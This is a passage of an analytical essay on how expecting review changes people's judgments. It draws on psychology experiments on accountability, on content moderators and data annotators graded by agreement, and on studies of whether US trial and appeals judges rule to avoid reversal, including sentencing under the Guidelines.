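Psychologists studied the same behaviour without paying people to agree. In the 1980s, Philip Tetlock and others ran experiments on accountability, meaning the expectation of having to justify one's views to somebody. They tested whether it matters if people know that person's views.

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people for their opinions on affirmative action quotas, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and capital punishment. They told some participants that their answers would be anonymous. The others expected to explain their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. Some of this second group knew nothing about their partner's views, while the rest were told either that the partner was consistently liberal or that the partner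 was consistently conservative.

Participants were first told about the conversation and, in some cases, about their partner. Half then wrote down their thoughts on each issue for a few minutes before giving their opinions, and the other half gave their opinions first. The table shows the average opinion on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher is more liberal. It also shows the complexity of the written thoughts, where 1 means seeing one side of an issue and 3 means recognising at least two.

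| Expected audience | Opinion, thoughts written first | Opinion, opinions given first | Complexity, thoughts written first | Complexity, opinions given first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 4.64 | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Views unknown | 4.68 | 4.50 | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 5.49 | 4.71 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 4.37 | 4.67 | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Among people who wrote their thoughts first, those expecting a liberal partner gave more liberal opinions than the anonymous group, and those expecting a conservative partner gave more conservative ones. Judging from the test statistics, the shifts were roughly 0.8 and 0.6 standard deviations, which is large for such mild pressure. The partner could not punish participants or overrule their answers. The partner was another participant, with no special knowledge or authority to set a rule, so the two innocent reasons for agreeing with a superior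 hardly apply.

People who gave their opinions first showed no significant shift. This surprised the researchers, who had expected people to move toward the audience's views automatically, to avoid the work of thinking. In that case, the order should not have mattered. Instead, people moved only after they'd had time to think. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that participants used that time to imagine how their partner saw the issues, and then adopted some of that perspective.

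The written thoughts fit this explanation. Although the instructions promised to keep these confidential, people expecting a liberal partner listed fewer conservative thoughts than the anonymous group (0.49 per issue against 0.78). When the researchers adjusted for the listed thoughts, the shift in opinions shrank but did not disappear. So at least part of the tailoring may happen before a person has a settled opinion to misreport. Unlike Prendergast's worker, who knows the honest answer and reports something else, some of these participants may have sincerely held the opinions they gave, so a firm would learn little by asking them whether they were telling the truth.

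When people didn't know the audience's views, their opinions barely moved, but those who wrote their thoughts first wrote more complex ones, apparently because they were trying to anticipate objections from either side. Their average complexity score of 2.05 is still low on a scale that goes up to 7, and people can see more sides of an issue without being right about it. None of the four questions had a correct answer to check against. Tetlock and colleagues do cite earlier experiments in which accountability reduced known errors of judgment, including overconfidence and a tendency to cling to first impressions.

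Accountability made people's thoughts simpler when they had already given their opinions, because they spent their effort on reasons why they were right. Tetlock and colleagues show where this can lead with a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw, in which decision makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board.

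Participants listed 2.7 times as many liberal thoughts as conservative ones, so moving toward a conservative partner meant moving away from what most of their peers believed. This may be why the conservative shift was smaller. Personality explained very little. The researchers expected socially anxious people to shift more, but found that they did not.

Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of Tetlock's research, describes a 1983 study in which people who knew their audience's views shifted their own views toward them but did not think in more complex ways. People who did not know their audience's views thought in more complex ways but did not shift their own. The 1989 experiment found both effects when people wrote down their thoughts before giving their opinions, and neither when they gave their opinions first.

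Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and found that accountability sometimes weakens biases, sometimes has no effect on them and sometimes makes them worse. Telling people that someone will review their work is therefore not a reliable way to improve it. The effect depends on what people know about the reviewer and on whether they learn of the review before or after they make up their minds.

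### From the laboratory to the workplace

Experienced professionals might resist this pressure better than participants in psychology experiments, or they might have learned to give in to it. Brown (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, tested account, research and creative staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about advertising copy. Accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they felt they had to answer to, rather than the most accurate information. Brown concluded that accountability works quite differently in complex management decisions than in the laboratory. However, the agencies had no money at stake in the simulation.

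Auditors are a natural group to study because audit firms already work in layers: junior staff write up their checks of a client's accounts in working papers, and more senior staff review them. An auditor who knows the reviewer well has better clues to their views than the worker in the flooded house example, but may also have to consider outside inspectors with different concerns. Aleksovska and colleagues (2019) searched the literature up to 2016 for experiments on accountability and found 266 in 211 studies. At least a dozen of the studies are about auditing, including judgments about fraud and about how large an error in the accounts has to be before it matters. But accountability is a broad topic. The same list includes studies of wage negotiators, shoppers and young footballers, and experimenters can make an auditor accountable without revealing the reviewer's views.

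Intelligence agencies face a similar choice about who reviews an analyst's work. The US National Academies point out that analysts may or may not know the reviewer's views, and that the reviewer may or may not tolerate dissent. Either could change what analysts say they think, or how they actually think. An agency that reads only the final reports can't easily tell which has happened. It could ask analysts in confidence whether they privately hold a different view, but they may not have one if the reviewer's known opinion has shaped how they read the evidence.

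A much larger experiment suggests that the pressure of accountability can be useful when the audience cares about outcomes. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters in a ten-month tournament to different kinds of accountability or to none. Earlier research had suggested that holding people accountable for outcomes tends to make their judgments worse, but this study found that it had long-term benefits in an uncertain and changing environment. These forecasters had little to gain from guessing a reviewer's opinion, because their forecasts would eventually prove right or wrong.

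Content moderators, who decide which posts a social media company should remove, rarely get that kind of answer. If a quality checker grades them by agreement scoring, they resemble Prendergast's worker more than anyone in these experiments did. The same is true of data annotators, who label images or text for training AI models, if the client accepts or rejects their labels without any other check. Both groups handle many similar cases and see which of their decisions the checker overturns, which gives them regular hints about the checker's views. Prendergast's model implies that their agreement rate should rise with experience even if their accuracy doesn't, so a company that tracked only the agreement rate would conclude that its training was working.

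The experiments with known audiences are only indirect evidence of how strongly moderators and annotators respond to a checker's views. Pay and job security give them more reason to conform than a ten-minute conversation with a stranger would. But they may have to decide too quickly to imagine the checker's point of view, and in the 1989 experiment, people who answered without time to do so did not shift toward their audience's views.

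### When agreement is what the organisation wants

A manager might reply that scoring moderators and annotators on agreement doesn't corrupt their work, because their job is to produce consistent decisions. Two people who post the same photograph should get the same decision, whichever moderator sees it. An annotator who uses their own definition of a vehicle will spoil a dataset, however thoughtful the definition is.

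This is right about questions the organisation has the authority to settle. Whether a mobility scooter counts as a vehicle depends on what the client wants to use the labels for, which an annotator can't tell from the picture. If the checker speaks for the client, an annotator who applies the checker's answer is following a legitimate rule, like the claims handler who refused a late claim.

But paying people to guess at a rule is a poor way to make them consistent. Suppose two workers estimate the repair bill for the same flooded house, each with their own evidence and their own hint about what the manager thinks. If both report honestly, the average squared gap between their reports is 0.4. If both try to match the manager, the gap is 0.8, because they misread the manager's view in different ways and rely on those misreadings more than honest workers would. Paying for agreement brings their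 reports closer together only if the variance of the noise in the hints is below one-sixth, meaning the manager's view is almost public.

The two workers would be more consistent if they had heard the same remark. The gap between their reports would be 0.08 when they try to match the manager and 0.32 when they are honest. But their reports would still be twice as far from the truth as honest ones, and a manager who saw how closely the two workers agreed might trust them more. Gossip about what the checker likes could have this effect among moderators who share an office.

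Publishing the rule would make decisions consistent without this guesswork. Moderators would know what the company had decided, the company could see whether the rule was good, and anyone could see when a checker had mistakenly departed from it. When moderators are scored only on agreement, they can't tell a checker's personal quirk from company policy, and they lose just as much by ignoring either.

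A manager can't settle other questions, such as whether a photograph shows a real injury or stage make-up, or whether a blurred shape at the edge of a road is a pedestrian. An annotator who notices that the checker rarely sees pedestrians in blurred pictures can raise their agreement rate by not labeling them. If the other annotators do the same, the client will receive very consistent labels that all omit the same pedestrians.

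## What US judges do when a higher court may overturn them

Federal judges in the United States hold office for life and are not paid to agree with a higher court, so they have less to fear from a reviewer than a content moderator does. A reversal can still hurt them, for reasons that Klein and Hume collect from other scholars. Lawyers and colleagues may think less of the judge's ability, promotion may become less likely, and the higher court may replace a ruling the judge likes with one that binds every court below it.

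Some observers, including judges, have written that judges dislike being reversed. But when one researcher surveyed appeals judges, they claimed not to care much, and trial judges gave similar answers in another set of interviews. Judges may be reluctant to admit that they fear reversal, so most researchers have looked at rulings instead. If judges write decisions to survive review, their rulings should move toward the higher court's preferences when review is more likely or a reversal would hurt them more.

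### How often higher courts overturn decisions

Most federal cases start in one of 94 district courts, usually before a single trial judge. The loser can appeal to the court of appeals for that region, or circuit, where three-judge panels hear most cases. The Supreme Court chooses to hear a small number of cases from the circuit courts. According to *The Behavior of Federal Judges* (Epstein, Landes and Posner, 2013), the district courts decide 6.9 times as many cases as the circuit courts and about 3,000 times as many as the Supreme Court.

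Published reversal rates for trial judges vary greatly, mainly because people count different things. The largest dataset, from Cohen and Dehejia's *Judges Judging Judges* (2024, last revised March 2026), covers about 400,000 appeals from 1985 to 2020. The table compares their rates with the one implied by Hübert's figures for the year to March 2015.

| Cases counted | Share that the circuits reversed or remanded |
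|---|---|
| Every case that a federal trial court closed | 1% |
| Appeals with an unpublished decision | 10–12% |
| All appeals in Cohen and Dehejia's data | 18% |
| Appeals with a published decision | 35–37% |

Most of the cases counted in the 1% were never appealed, whereas Cohen and Dehejia's 18% covers only appeals that a panel decided on the merits. About half of the appeals in the official records had no match in their second source, mostly because the court had dismissed them on procedural grounds such as late filing. If none of the unmatched appeals ended in a reversal, including them would lower the 18% to about 9%.

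Panels also choose which decisions to publish. They tend to publish when a case raises a new legal question or the judges disagree, and they are more likely to overturn the trial judge in those cases. The reversal rate in published opinions is therefore about twice the average for all appeals. Panels published a larger share of their decisions in the 1980s, which may partly explain why Cohen and Dehejia's overall rate was as high as 38% in that decade and below 20% from the 1990s onward.

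"Reversal" is also a broad term. Cohen and Dehejia count any change to the trial judge's decision, including a partial reversal or a remand, so a judge who got nine points right and one wrong may count as reversed.

A judge who wanted to avoid being overturned would need to know how much the choice of ruling changes the risk. Klein and Hume's data on search-and-seizure cases allow an estimate for the Supreme Court. With average values in their formula, an ordinary case had about a 16% chance of reaching the Court if the circuit judges ruled against its expected view, and about 2% if they ruled in line with it. So a circuit judge who hated reversals had something to gain from compliance.

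### Do trial judges move with the circuit above them?

Trial judges face much closer supervision than circuit judges, so fear of reversal should be easier to find among them. Randazzo (2008), in *Strategic Anticipation and the Hierarchy of Justice in U.S. District Courts*, measured how far trial judges' own politics influenced their rulings in a sample of district court cases from 1925 to 1996 that the circuit courts later reviewed. When judges could expect a hostile response on appeal, that influence fell by about half. The pattern held in civil liberties and economic cases, but not in criminal ones.

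The effect was small even before it was halved. Epstein and colleagues cite a survey of earlier research which found that politics affects votes about twice as strongly in the Supreme Court as in the circuit courts, and they find that it matters even less in the district courts.

Randazzo's result also depends on the choice of statistical method. It appears only in a model that assumes trial judges anticipate the appeal, and not with conventional methods. Conventional methods may miss strategic behaviour, as Randazzo argues, but a finding that appears in only one model deserves less confidence than one that appears in several. The sample also contains only appealed cases, so it leaves out rulings that were so unlikely to be reversed that the loser didn't appeal.

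Olson and Rivero (2022), in *Appellate Court Influence over District Courts in the United States*, followed trial judges as the circuits above them changed. They used two-way fixed effects, a method that compares each judge with the same judge in other years and removes changes that affected all judges at once. This let them test whether judges rule more liberally when their own circuit moves to the left and other circuits don't.

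Across 99,188 decisions, trial judges' rulings shifted modestly with the ideology of their circuit's judges. When the average liberalism of a circuit's panels rose by one point, a large move on the ideology scale Olson and Rivero used, the share of liberal rulings rose by about 6 percentage points. Nearly all of this increase came from civil rights and civil liberties cases, where the share rose by about 14 percentage points. The share changed little in economic cases and not at all in criminal cases.

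The judges also responded more to the circuit's politics in districts that sent more cases to appeal, as fear of reversal would predict. In estimates that adjust for the judge, the year and the type of case, the circuit's politics made almost no difference where nobody appealed. Where appeals equalled a tenth of the cases closed, a one-point shift in the circuit's politics moved rulings by about 5 percentage points. Higher reversal rates also strengthened the response.

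These last results are less secure than the main one. The link with appeal rates is not statistically significant in the two simplest versions. The estimate for reversal rates shrinks from 7.4 to 1.3 as the adjustments become finer, and the smaller estimate is not significant at the usual 5% level. The comparison also covers only about a dozen circuits. When Olson and Rivero used the politics of the circuit's median judge instead of the average politics of its judges, even the main link disappeared.

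Olson and Rivero also tested two reasons why judges might want to avoid reversal. If judges follow the circuit to win promotion, newer judges and those who share the president's party should respond more strongly. If they follow it to avoid redoing cases, busier judges should respond more. After adjusting for differences between judges, Olson and Rivero found no sign of either pattern. The remaining explanations are embarrassment, the wish to protect a policy, or a motive unrelated to reversal.

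### What judges publish and what they do after a reversal

A judge can choose how much reasoning to make public without changing any ruling. *What Do Federal District Judges Want?* (Choi, Gulati and Posner, 2012) used data from 2001 and 2002 to compare district judges in politically uniform circuits with those in mixed ones. Judges in uniform circuits, who can more easily guess what an appeals panel will accept, published more opinions and were affirmed more often. Those in mixed circuits published fewer opinions, but of higher quality.

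Choi and colleagues conclude that judges try to limit their workload while improving their reputations and chances of promotion. This is hard to reconcile with Olson and Rivero's results, unless ambition affects what judges publish without affecting who wins. But Choi and colleagues compared different parts of the country over only two years, and circuits differ in more than their politics. A uniform circuit might also affirm more often because its trial judges think the same way.

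If judges under mixed circuits write better opinions because they can't guess who will review them, that is a benefit of review. Tetlock and colleagues found a similar effect when people had to explain themselves to someone whose views they didn't know.

After a circuit court reverses a district judge and sends the case back, it may review the same case again, so the judge risks a second reversal. Boyd (2015), in *The Hierarchical Influence of Courts of Appeals on District Courts*, studied cases from 29 district courts between 2000 and 2004 that the circuits had reversed and sent back, to find out when the outcome changed the second time. The content and context of the circuit's opinion made a large difference to whether it changed.

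Boyd's earlier dissertation, *Placing Federal District Courts in the Judicial Hierarchy* (2009), gives more detail on 1,045 remanded cases. Boyd traced them through court dockets, which also record settlements that leave no written opinion. The two features of the circuit's opinion that stood out were how specific its instructions were and whether the circuit had published it.

Trial judges who carry out detailed instructions are doing their job, so we can't tell from the first finding whether they act from fear or obedience. The second finding suggests fear more strongly. A circuit's order binds the trial judge in that case even if the opinion is unpublished, so publication shouldn't matter to a judge who only wants to obey, but it might matter to one who worries about reputation, because more people will read the criticism. However, circuits are more likely to publish when a case is important,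 and those may be the cases in which the original mistake decided who won. Boyd's data also begin after the circuit has reversed the judge, so they don't cover what judges do to avoid a first reversal.

### Studies in which the threat of reversal made no difference

Klein and Hume's test, in which circuit judges agreed with the Supreme Court's expected view slightly less often when review was likelier, is the best-known evidence against fear of reversal. They estimated the chance of review from things the judges could see before deciding:

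- whether the trial judge had published an opinion, which suggests an important case
- whether the full circuit was hearing the case instead of a panel of three
- whether the circuits disagreed about the law
- how many cases the circuits were deciding that year

The circuit judges ruled the way the Supreme Court was likely to rule in 50 of the 52 cases with the lowest chance of review, and in five of the nine cases with the highest chance.

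One objection is that the Supreme Court prefers to review hard and important cases. Circuit judges may not know what the Court wants in a hard case, and they may care too much about an important one to give way. Klein and Hume adjusted for how predictable the Court was, and they point out that the objection doesn't apply to changes in caseload. The circuits decided 2,681 cases in 1961 and 19,322 in 1990, so the risk that the Supreme Court would review any particular case fell sharply. If fear of reversal had kept circuit judges in agreement with the Court, they should have disagreed with it more often as the risk fell. Their agreement dropped by only one or two percentage points, but the margin of error is about 12 points in either direction, so a moderate effect is still possible.

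One result did support the idea that fear of reversal influences judges. Klein and Hume found that circuits the Supreme Court had recently reversed disproportionately often were more likely to agree with it. The difference was about four percentage points between a circuit at the 80th percentile for recent reversals and one at the 20th. But the Supreme Court was no more likely to review the next case from a circuit with a bad recent record, so these judges may have been reacting to a threat that didn't exist.

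Klein and Hume also discuss a study of circuit panels reviewing how government agencies had interpreted the law. The Supreme Court had told judges to defer to the agencies. Judges were more willing to do so against their own politics when the panel was politically split, perhaps because a colleague could dissent and alert the Supreme Court. The study gives only mixed support for fear of reversal as the explanation. The Supreme Court leaned conservative at the time, so that fear should have made liberal judges more cautious than conservative ones, but the researchers found the opposite.

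Klein and Hume measured circuit judges' agreement with the Supreme Court by inferring the Court's view from the facts of each search. They used a type of model that had accounted for about three-quarters of the Court's own decisions. Circuit judges matched the model's predictions 78.7% of the time, about as often as the Supreme Court itself, although the Court hears harder cases. Some of the apparent disobedience is probably error in the model's predictions, which would make any effect of fear of reversal harder to detect.

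Klein and Hume suspect that fear of reversal affects some decisions and sometimes the wording of opinions. But they were asking whether it explains why lower courts mostly comply, which they compare to asking why most people obey the law. Extra police patrols may reduce drug dealing in a neighbourhood, but that doesn't mean fear of arrest is why most people don't sell drugs.

Their null result also conflicts less with the other studies than it seems to. Search-and-seizure disputes usually arise in criminal cases, and neither Randazzo nor Olson and Rivero found that trial judges responded to their circuits in criminal cases. And the Supreme Court is unlikely to review any given circuit decision, since the circuits decide more than 400 cases for each one it decides, according to Epstein and colleagues' figures.

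*Judicial Compliance in District Courts* (Chen and Frankenreiter, 2022) studied trial judges' decisions in cases that were already under way when a higher court announced a new ruling. The ruling therefore couldn't have influenced who decided to sue, and because courts assign judges at random, its direction was partly a matter of luck. Trial judges were 29 to 37 percentage points more likely to rule the same way as the higher court when the new ruling was in the same area of law and when the higher court had decided on the merits. Reversals had no significant effect.

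A shift of 29 to 37 points is far larger than anything in the studies that support fear of reversal. But a new precedent changes both the law and the risk of reversal, since a trial judge who ignores it is likely to be overturned. The size of the shift therefore shows that precedent affects decisions, but not whether judges are following the law or avoiding reversal. The lack of a statistically significant effect from reversals is better evidence against fear, because a judge who feared reversal ought to respond when the higher court overturns decisions. Even so, the effect may be small or badly measured rather than absent.

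The 2022 paper calls its results "clean evidence" that judges are motivated to follow the law. The journal version, *Judicial compliance in district courts* (Chen, 2023), has the same figures but drops the word "clean". Both versions argue mainly against the idea that judges care only about policy, rather than the idea that they fear reversal.

### How to tell obedience from fear

Kim points out in *Lower Court Discretion* that trial judges have a legal duty to follow their circuit's precedents as well as the Supreme Court's. An obedient judge with no fear of reversal would therefore have moved left with the circuit, as Olson and Rivero's judges did. More appeals also produce more precedents, which could explain why judges followed the circuit more closely where appeals were common.

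Other innocent explanations would also fit the data. Klein and Hume suggest that busy judges may save time by asking how federal courts normally decide a certain kind of case. Judges on lower and higher courts have also had similar legal training, so they may often reach the same answer independently.

To separate fear from obedience, researchers need a change that would affect one judge and not the other.

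| What changes | A judge who only wants to follow the law | A judge who fears reversal |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit issues a new precedent | Follows it | Follows it |
| New judges join the circuit but have not yet written any opinions | Does not change | Moves toward the new judges' views |
| Appeals become more common while the precedents stay the same | Does not change | Moves toward the circuit's views |
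| The circuit starts deferring to trial judges on some type of decision | May use the new freedom | Uses the new freedom |

New appointments could provide a good test if researchers looked at trial rulings from the first few months, before the new judges had changed the law. Olson and Rivero's yearly data combine the effects of new judges and the precedents they set. Klein and Hume came closer to isolating the effect of the chance of review, but the cases likely to reach the Supreme Court were unusual in other ways.

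Changes in the standard of review may not show whether trial judges are trying to avoid reversal or simply obeying the law. Epstein and colleagues describe a "paradox of discretion": the more faithfully circuits defer to trial judges on questions such as whether a witness is credible, the more freedom trial judges have to follow their own politics. But deference also means that the choice legally belongs to the trial judge, so an obedient judge may use that freedom too. Studies of sentencing, discussed in the next section, have the same problem.

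A cleaner test would be for a circuit to choose some cases at random for automatic review and tell the trial judges before they ruled. On average, the law and the evidence would be the same in the chosen cases as in the rest. Knowing about the review might make judges more careful, but it shouldn't push them toward the views of whichever party's presidents had appointed most of the circuit's judges.

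### When the same ruling survives one panel but not another

If higher courts overturned only wrong decisions, a judge who tried to survive review would end up trying to be right. Cohen and Dehejia's data show that the federal courts are far from this. Circuits assign cases to panels more or less at random, so panels with different politics should hear similar cases. The table gives their estimates of how often panels after 2000 overturned the trial judge in published decisions, grouped by the party of the presidents who appointed the panel judges and the trial judge.

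| Panel | Trial judge appointed by a Republican | Trial judge appointed by a Democrat |
|---|---|---|
| Three Republican appointees | 38.7% | 39.9% |
| Two Republican, one Democratic | 40.2% | 40.3% |
| One Republican, two Democratic | 43.2% | 42.6% |
| Three Democratic appointees | 47.5% | 46.0% |

In published cases, a Republican-appointed trial judge was almost nine percentage points more likely to be overturned by three Democratic appointees than by three Republican ones. Panels choose what to publish, so published cases could differ between Democratic and Republican panels. But when Cohen and Dehejia include every appeal since 1985, published or not, the gap is still 6.3 points, compared with an average reversal rate of 18%.

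The party of the appointing president is a crude measure of a judge's views, though knowing which president of that party made the appointment may not add much. In *Does Party Affiliation Trump Appointing President?*, Kastellec and Sapiro-Gheiler (2026) found that panels with Trump appointees did not produce more conservative outcomes than panels with other Republican appointees.

Cohen and Dehejia warn that different reversal rates don't mean anyone decided incorrectly, because judges from the two parties may hold different legal philosophies. This is reasonable when the law is open to dispute. But one panel would uphold some rulings that another would overturn, so surviving appeal isn't a reliable sign that the trial judge was right. For the same reason, reversal rates are a poor way to grade individual judges.

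Panels also treated trial judges from their own party slightly better. Panels of three Democratic appointees overturned Republican-appointed trial judges about 1.6 percentage points more often than Democratic-appointed ones, and panels of three Republican appointees favoured Republican-appointed judges by about 1.3 points. In the latest version of the paper, the favouritism is concentrated in ideological cases, such as those about abortion or capital punishment, which suggests that shared legal views matter more than party loyalty. In the November 2025 version, Cohen and Dehejia had found it in other cases too and concluded nearly the opposite, so the explanation is less certain than the overall pattern.

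A trial judge can't use any of this by studying the panel, because nobody knows who will be on it. Boyd and Spriggs (2009), in *An Examination of Strategic Anticipation of Appellate Court Preferences*, note that one circuit may disclose the names only seven days before a session. If we average the table over the mix of panels in Cohen and Dehejia's full dataset, trial judges from both parties face nearly the same reversal rate, about 42%. Shavell's model would lead us to expect this when reviewers' leanings vary and the trial judge can't foresee them.

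The leanings don't cancel out if one party has appointed most of a circuit's judges. Epstein and colleagues cite a study of the Eighth Circuit when Republican appointees dominated it, which found that the court reversed Democratic-appointed trial judges at a significantly higher rate than Republican-appointed ones. *Appellate Court Supervision in the Federal Judiciary*, by Haire, Lindquist and Songer, found that the result in published civil rights appeals from 1971 to 1999 depended on how well the trial court's position matched the circuit's preferences. A trial judge in a lopsided circuit could therefore try to avoid reversals by ruling closer to what the circuit's majority prefers.

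## How judges choose grounds that are hard to review

A trial judge who disagrees with the circuit may still be able to keep the preferred outcome by basing it on a ground that appeals courts rarely reject. One way is to present a legal ruling as a finding of fact, as in the earlier example.

*Strategic Instruments* (Tiller and Spiller, 1999) modelled how courts and government agencies choose grounds that are hard to review. A court that wants to strike down an agency's policy can hold that the agency misread the statute, a ruling of law, or that it reasoned badly from the evidence. The second ruling depends more on the facts and is harder to overturn. *The Strategy of Judging* (Smith and Tiller, 2002) tested the idea on appeals court decisions about the US Environmental Protection Agency and found support for it.

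### Why appeals courts defer to findings of fact

Appeals courts overturn a trial judge's finding of fact only if it is "clearly erroneous". The U.S. Supreme Court's *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City, North Carolina* (1985) shows how much this standard protects such findings. Phyllis Anderson, a 39-year-old teacher, applied to run the city's recreation programme and lost to a 24-year-old man. The trial judge found that the hiring committee had discriminated against her, partly because it had asked only Anderson how her spouse felt about the job. One committee member admitted making a comment to the man about his new bride, but the judge took this as a joke. The circuit court read the transcript, took the comment seriously and reversed.

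The Supreme Court restored the trial judge's decision. A transcript couldn't show whether the committee member had been joking, but the trial judge had heard her tone of voice. The Court also gave reasons for deferring to findings that don't depend on seeing the witnesses. Trial judges become good at finding facts through practice, finding the facts again would use a lot of resources and add little accuracy, and the parties have already had to persuade one judge.

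Anderson and the city disagreed about which applicant was better qualified. The Supreme Court found both views plausible and would have accepted either from a trial judge. A finding can therefore survive review without being correct. The Court said it did not claim to know better than the appeals court what had happened ten years earlier.

The Court foresaw the tactic and warned that a judge can't protect a finding just by calling it a judgment about credibility, because documents may contradict the witness or the story may make no sense. But if two witnesses tell coherent, plausible stories and no outside evidence contradicts either, an appeals court can almost never overturn the trial judge's choice between them.

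If factual disputes give judges more freedom, their politics should matter more in those disputes. Smith (2014), in *Law, Fact, and the Threat of Reversal From Above*, found this among circuit judges reviewing government agencies. Liberal and conservative judges ruled very similarly in disputes that were almost entirely about law. The more a dispute was about facts, the more their policy preferences affected the result.

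However, Smith used a computer analysis of the judges' own opinions to measure how factual each dispute was. A dispute may look factual because it was, or because the judge chose to write about the facts, and only the second would be review-proofing.

### Two routes to the same sentence

Researchers can study judges' choices more closely in criminal sentencing, because federal judges have had to record how they reached each sentence. Until 2005, they had to follow the US Sentencing Guidelines, which set out ranges of prison time in a table with 43 offence levels as rows and six categories of criminal history as columns.

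The crime sets a starting level, which the judge adjusts for particular facts, such as whether the defendant obstructed justice. When the Guidelines were binding, a judge who still thought the range was wrong could depart from it only after concluding that the case had features the Guidelines did not adequately account for. Circuit courts deferred to adjustments because they are mostly findings of fact, but reviewed departures, which also required a legal conclusion, more strictly.

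Suppose a drug courier with almost no criminal record is at level 30, and the judge thinks 78 months is the right sentence.

| | Adjustment | Departure |
|---|---|---|
| What the judge concludes | The courier was only a "minor" participant | The courier's family responsibilities are exceptional |
| Offence level | Falls from 30 to 28 | Stays at 30 |
| Range | 78–97 months | 97–121 months |
| Sentence | 78 months, within the range | 78 months, 19 below the range |
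| Main question on appeal | Was the finding clearly wrong? | Does the law allow a departure for this reason? |

The courier serves the same time either way, but the departure is much riskier for the judge. Circuit courts had overturned departures based on family responsibilities, whereas "minor" is vague enough to give a judge wide discretion. A judge who instead called the courier a "minimal" participant could subtract four levels, lowering the range to 63–78 months.

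A judge who believes the courier played a minor part should make the adjustment, so a single sentencing decision can't show whether the judge chose that ground to avoid reversal. But if judges are choosing grounds for that reason, we would expect them to use departures less when the circuit is likely to object, and to keep using adjustments as often as before.

### What judges did under friendly and unfriendly circuits

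In *Strategic Judging Under the U.S. Sentencing Guidelines*, Schanzenbach and Tiller (2007) assumed that Democratic appointees prefer shorter sentences than Republican appointees do for violent crime, theft and drug offences. They predicted that a Democratic appointee would therefore make larger downward departures when Democratic appointees also held a majority on the circuit, and they tested this prediction.

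Schanzenbach and Tiller's 2005 working paper, an earlier version of the article, covers 365,062 people sentenced between 1992 and 2001. The records don't identify the judge, so the researchers followed how sentences in each district changed as the share of Democratic appointees on its bench rose or fell. The table gives their estimates for violent, theft and drug crimes, comparing a bench of all Democratic appointees with one of all Republican appointees. The 95% margins of error are for the last comparison.

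| What they measured | Gap under a Republican-majority circuit | Extra gap under a Democratic-majority circuit | Margin of error on the extra gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total sentence | 5.6 months shorter | 6.1 months shorter | ±7.9 |
| Offence level after adjustments | 0.44 levels lower | 0.07 levels lower | ±0.57 |
| Sentence in cases without departures | 7.0 months shorter | 5.3 months shorter | ±7.0 |
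| Departures, leaving out those the prosecution requested | 1.7 months shorter | 6.6 months shorter | ±5.7 |

The departures fit the prediction. Democratic and Republican appointees hardly differed in how far they departed under Republican-majority circuits, but the gap grew by more than six months under Democratic-majority circuits. Departures became larger but not significantly more common. Democratic appointees also set lower offence levels than Republican appointees, but that difference was about the same whichever party's appointees controlled the circuit.

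On average across both kinds of circuit, Democratic appointees gave sentences about seven months shorter than Republican appointees did, for crimes with an average sentence of 70 months. But when Schanzenbach and Tiller compared defendants with the same adjusted offence level, they could no longer detect a difference between the parties. Much of the disagreement was in the findings of fact, so a reviewer who accepted those findings and checked only whether the sentence matched them would have missed it.

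The evidence that judges treated the two routes differently is weaker than it first appears. The circuit's politics had an estimated effect of 5.3 months in cases without departures, not much less than the 6.6 months for departures. Only the effect for departures is statistically significant, but the margins of error are so wide that the true effects could be the same. The offence levels support the theory better, although their margin of error is also wide enough to allow for an effect of several months.

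Judges could also have departed because they were following precedent, if circuits with Democratic majorities had issued rulings that accept more reasons for leniency. Plea bargains are another complication, because they produced more than 90% of sentences and lawyers may have agreed on facts they expected the judge to accept.

*Policing Politics at Sentencing* (Bibas, Schanzenbach and Tiller, 2009) reports that Republican appointees, by contrast, did not depart upward more often under friendly circuits, and explains that they seldom needed to. The Guidelines already set high sentences, and their chapter of general adjustments lists ten that increase the offence level and only two that reduce it. Judges could usually lengthen a sentence through findings of fact but more often had to risk a departure to shorten one, so review restrained lenient judges more than harsh ones.

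Schanzenbach and Tiller say they can't tell whether Democratic appointees were too lenient or Republican appointees too harsh. Their data also can't show how many of the findings behind the adjustments were true, because sentencing records contain only what the judge found. If a judge found that a courier was a minor participant when he actually ran the operation, the records would not show the mistake.

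### What happened when the standard of review changed

The standard of review for departures has changed several times. In 1996 the Supreme Court told circuits to defer more to trial judges, in 2003 Congress ordered them to examine departures afresh, and in 2005 the Supreme Court made the Guidelines advisory and told circuits to ask only whether a sentence was reasonable. These changes let researchers study what judges do when review becomes stricter or looser, without comparing friendly circuits with unfriendly ones.

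*Do Standards of Review Matter?* (Fischman and Schanzenbach, 2011) found that Democratic appointees were more lenient than Republican appointees, and that the difference grew significantly when review was deferential. It concluded that the prospect of reversal meaningfully constrains trial judges.

The gap between judges' sentences is a good measure of how much review constrains them. Suppose the sentencing range starts at 97 months, and one judge thinks 97 is right for a certain defendant while another thinks 70 is. The second judge might give 90 months under strict review, to avoid a reversal, but 75 under deferential review. The gap grows from 7 months to 22, although neither judge has changed their mind about what the defendant deserves. If review had no influence, the gap would have stayed the same.

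This shows that review constrains judges, but not that they fear it, since a judge who obeys the law might also use the freedom that deference allows. The 2005 change is especially hard to interpret because the Supreme Court loosened both the Guidelines and appellate review at the same time.

Judges appointed before the Guidelines existed didn't respond to changes in the standard of review. They departed from the Guidelines more often and gave shorter sentences than newer judges, and the size of these differences didn't vary significantly with the standard. Fischman and Schanzenbach suggest that review constrains judges less when they have less respect for the rules the higher court is enforcing.

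That is plausible, since these judges had begun their careers with almost complete freedom over sentences. A judge who regards the Guidelines as a mistake may feel little shame at being reversed for ignoring them. In Hübert's model, this judge would have a low k, which represents how much a judge minds being reversed. But these judges were also older on average, and may have cared less about promotion or kept to old habits. Whatever the reason, a higher court can't assume that stricter review will affect all lower-court judges equally.

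A smaller gap also means only that judges agree more. If the second judge in the example was right about the defendant, strict review made the sentence worse by raising it from 75 months to 90. Fischman and Schanzenbach's comparison can't distinguish this from strict review correcting a judge who was too lenient.

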